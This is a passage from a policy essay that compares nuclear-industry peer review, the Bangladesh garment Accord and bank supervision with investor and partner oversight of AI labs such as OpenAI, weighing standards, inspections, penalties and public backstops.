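The review blamed the bank's directors and managers first, for failing to manage its risks. Supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and when they did find weaknesses, they did not do enough to get them fixed. In a letter quoted by bankregblog in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, Michael Barr, who led the review, also blamed a policy change that "impeded effective supervision".

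The supervisors could examine the bank, require answers and issue orders, which gave them more power than any AI investor has. They were too slow to use those powers, but they left enough of a record for the review to reconstruct their mistakes. Formal oversight by a regulator or a board can fail in this way, and so could oversight by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

Because the findings were secret, outsiders could not press the supervisors to act on them. The research on enforcement orders suggests that earlier publication could have shamed the bank into fixing its problems or set off the run sooner.

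### Comparing the safeguards

The table compares these systems with what is publicly known about AI partner channels.

| | INPO | Brands' own checks before 2013 | Accord | Bank supervision | AI partner channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written standard | Yes, above the legal minimum | Often a brand's own code | Yes, shared by all brands | Yes, in law | None announced for OpenAI's meetings |
| Inspection | Every two years, by experts | By or for each brand | Independent | By officials | Technical access for some partners |
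| Record | Report and grade | Varied | Report and repair plan | Findings and orders | None published |
| Credible penalty | Peer pressure and insurance costs | Lost orders from one brand | Lost orders for factories, arbitration for brands | Formal orders, if supervisors use them | Less money or computing power |
| Public backstop | NRC can close a plant | Weak | Weak | Supervisors are public officials | Attorneys general and new AI laws |
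| What the public sees | Very little | Little | Progress at each factory | Formal orders, since 1989 | Occasional announcements |

Secrecy alone doesn't seem to ruin private oversight, because INPO is secretive and has probably worked. But its secrecy is limited, since the NRC's inspectors can read its reports and INPO tells the NRC about serious problems. A plant's manager could have ignored a grade much more easily if no one else had seen it.

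Informality looks more damaging. Brands had leverage over their suppliers both before and after Rana Plaza, but the Accord added a shared standard, independent inspectors and a duty that others could enforce. It also added publicity, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each change contributed. INPO uses a formal assessment too. At its annual meeting, executives privately discuss a grade that took 20 people several weeks to produce, so the process is more formal than the meeting might appear.

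The Accord's results suggest that private oversight doesn't always need a public backstop. Without one, it needs a strong contract or someone else who can punish failure. The oil spill commission gave two examples of voluntary systems that had neither. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission began letting large investment banks assess much of their own risk. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities avoided federal rules on toxic coal ash by adopting a voluntary plan. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

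AI partner channels are particularly weak on penalties. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board apparently had none to deter Microsoft's test in India, and withholding money or computing power may hurt a partner as much as the lab. INPO has smaller penalties that it can use every year, such as making a chief executive give an awkward explanation in front of 25 others. The brands in the Alliance had a harsher penalty, but they could use it with little harm to themselves because they had hundreds of other factories to buy from, while Microsoft can't replace OpenAI so easily.

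The public backstop for AI is stronger than the one Bangladesh had in 2013, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows, but much weaker than the one behind INPO. A nuclear plant can't operate without an NRC licence, whereas an American lab doesn't need a regulator's permission to release a model.

### Why AI investors are different

Microsoft, Google and Amazon compete with the AI labs they fund, which makes the nuclear industry a poor comparison in one important respect. In INPO's early years, most nuclear companies were price-regulated utilities serving their own regions, so they had little to gain from one another's secrets. Clothing brands compete with each other but seldom with the factories that sew for them.

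The oil industry was closer to AI in this respect. Michael Bromwich, then the offshore drilling regulator, warned that companies might not want inspections to reveal their confidential technology to one another. The oil spill commission added that executives would need to know that working together on safety wouldn't expose them to antitrust claims. It proposed a separate institute, with its own inspectors and no role in lobbying, that would share safety lessons while protecting trade secrets. A similar institute would probably suit AI labs better than inspection by their investors.

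AI companies are also less likely than nuclear operators to suffer from one another's failures. A disaster at one lab might bring strict rules for all of them, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. But a smaller failure could send customers to a competitor, and Microsoft, which has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, might keep much of the business if customers switched between the two.

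Models also change faster than power plants. INPO can spend six weeks reviewing a reactor that will run for decades, but an AI lab may release another model before a review that long has led to any changes. INPO's inspectors know what a well-run plant looks like, while experts still disagree about how to test models for some dangers.

Unions held three of the Accord's seven seats, so the workers at risk were represented. OpenAI's announcement of its stakeholder meetings named partners and investors, but nobody representing the people a model might harm.

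An insurer might be a better private overseer than an investor, since it pays for accidents and doesn't share in the profits from an early launch. But it would have to cover harm to other people. The insurer that saw INPO's reports covered damage to the plants and the cost of replacing their electricity. In 1991 the companies that insured against harm to other people did not receive the reports, as GAO noted. This mattered less for nuclear power than it would for AI, because a nuclear accident that threatens the neighbours usually wrecks the reactor too. An AI model can do great damage to other people and leave the lab's own property untouched, so an insurer that covered only the lab's own losses would have little reason to ask about that risk.
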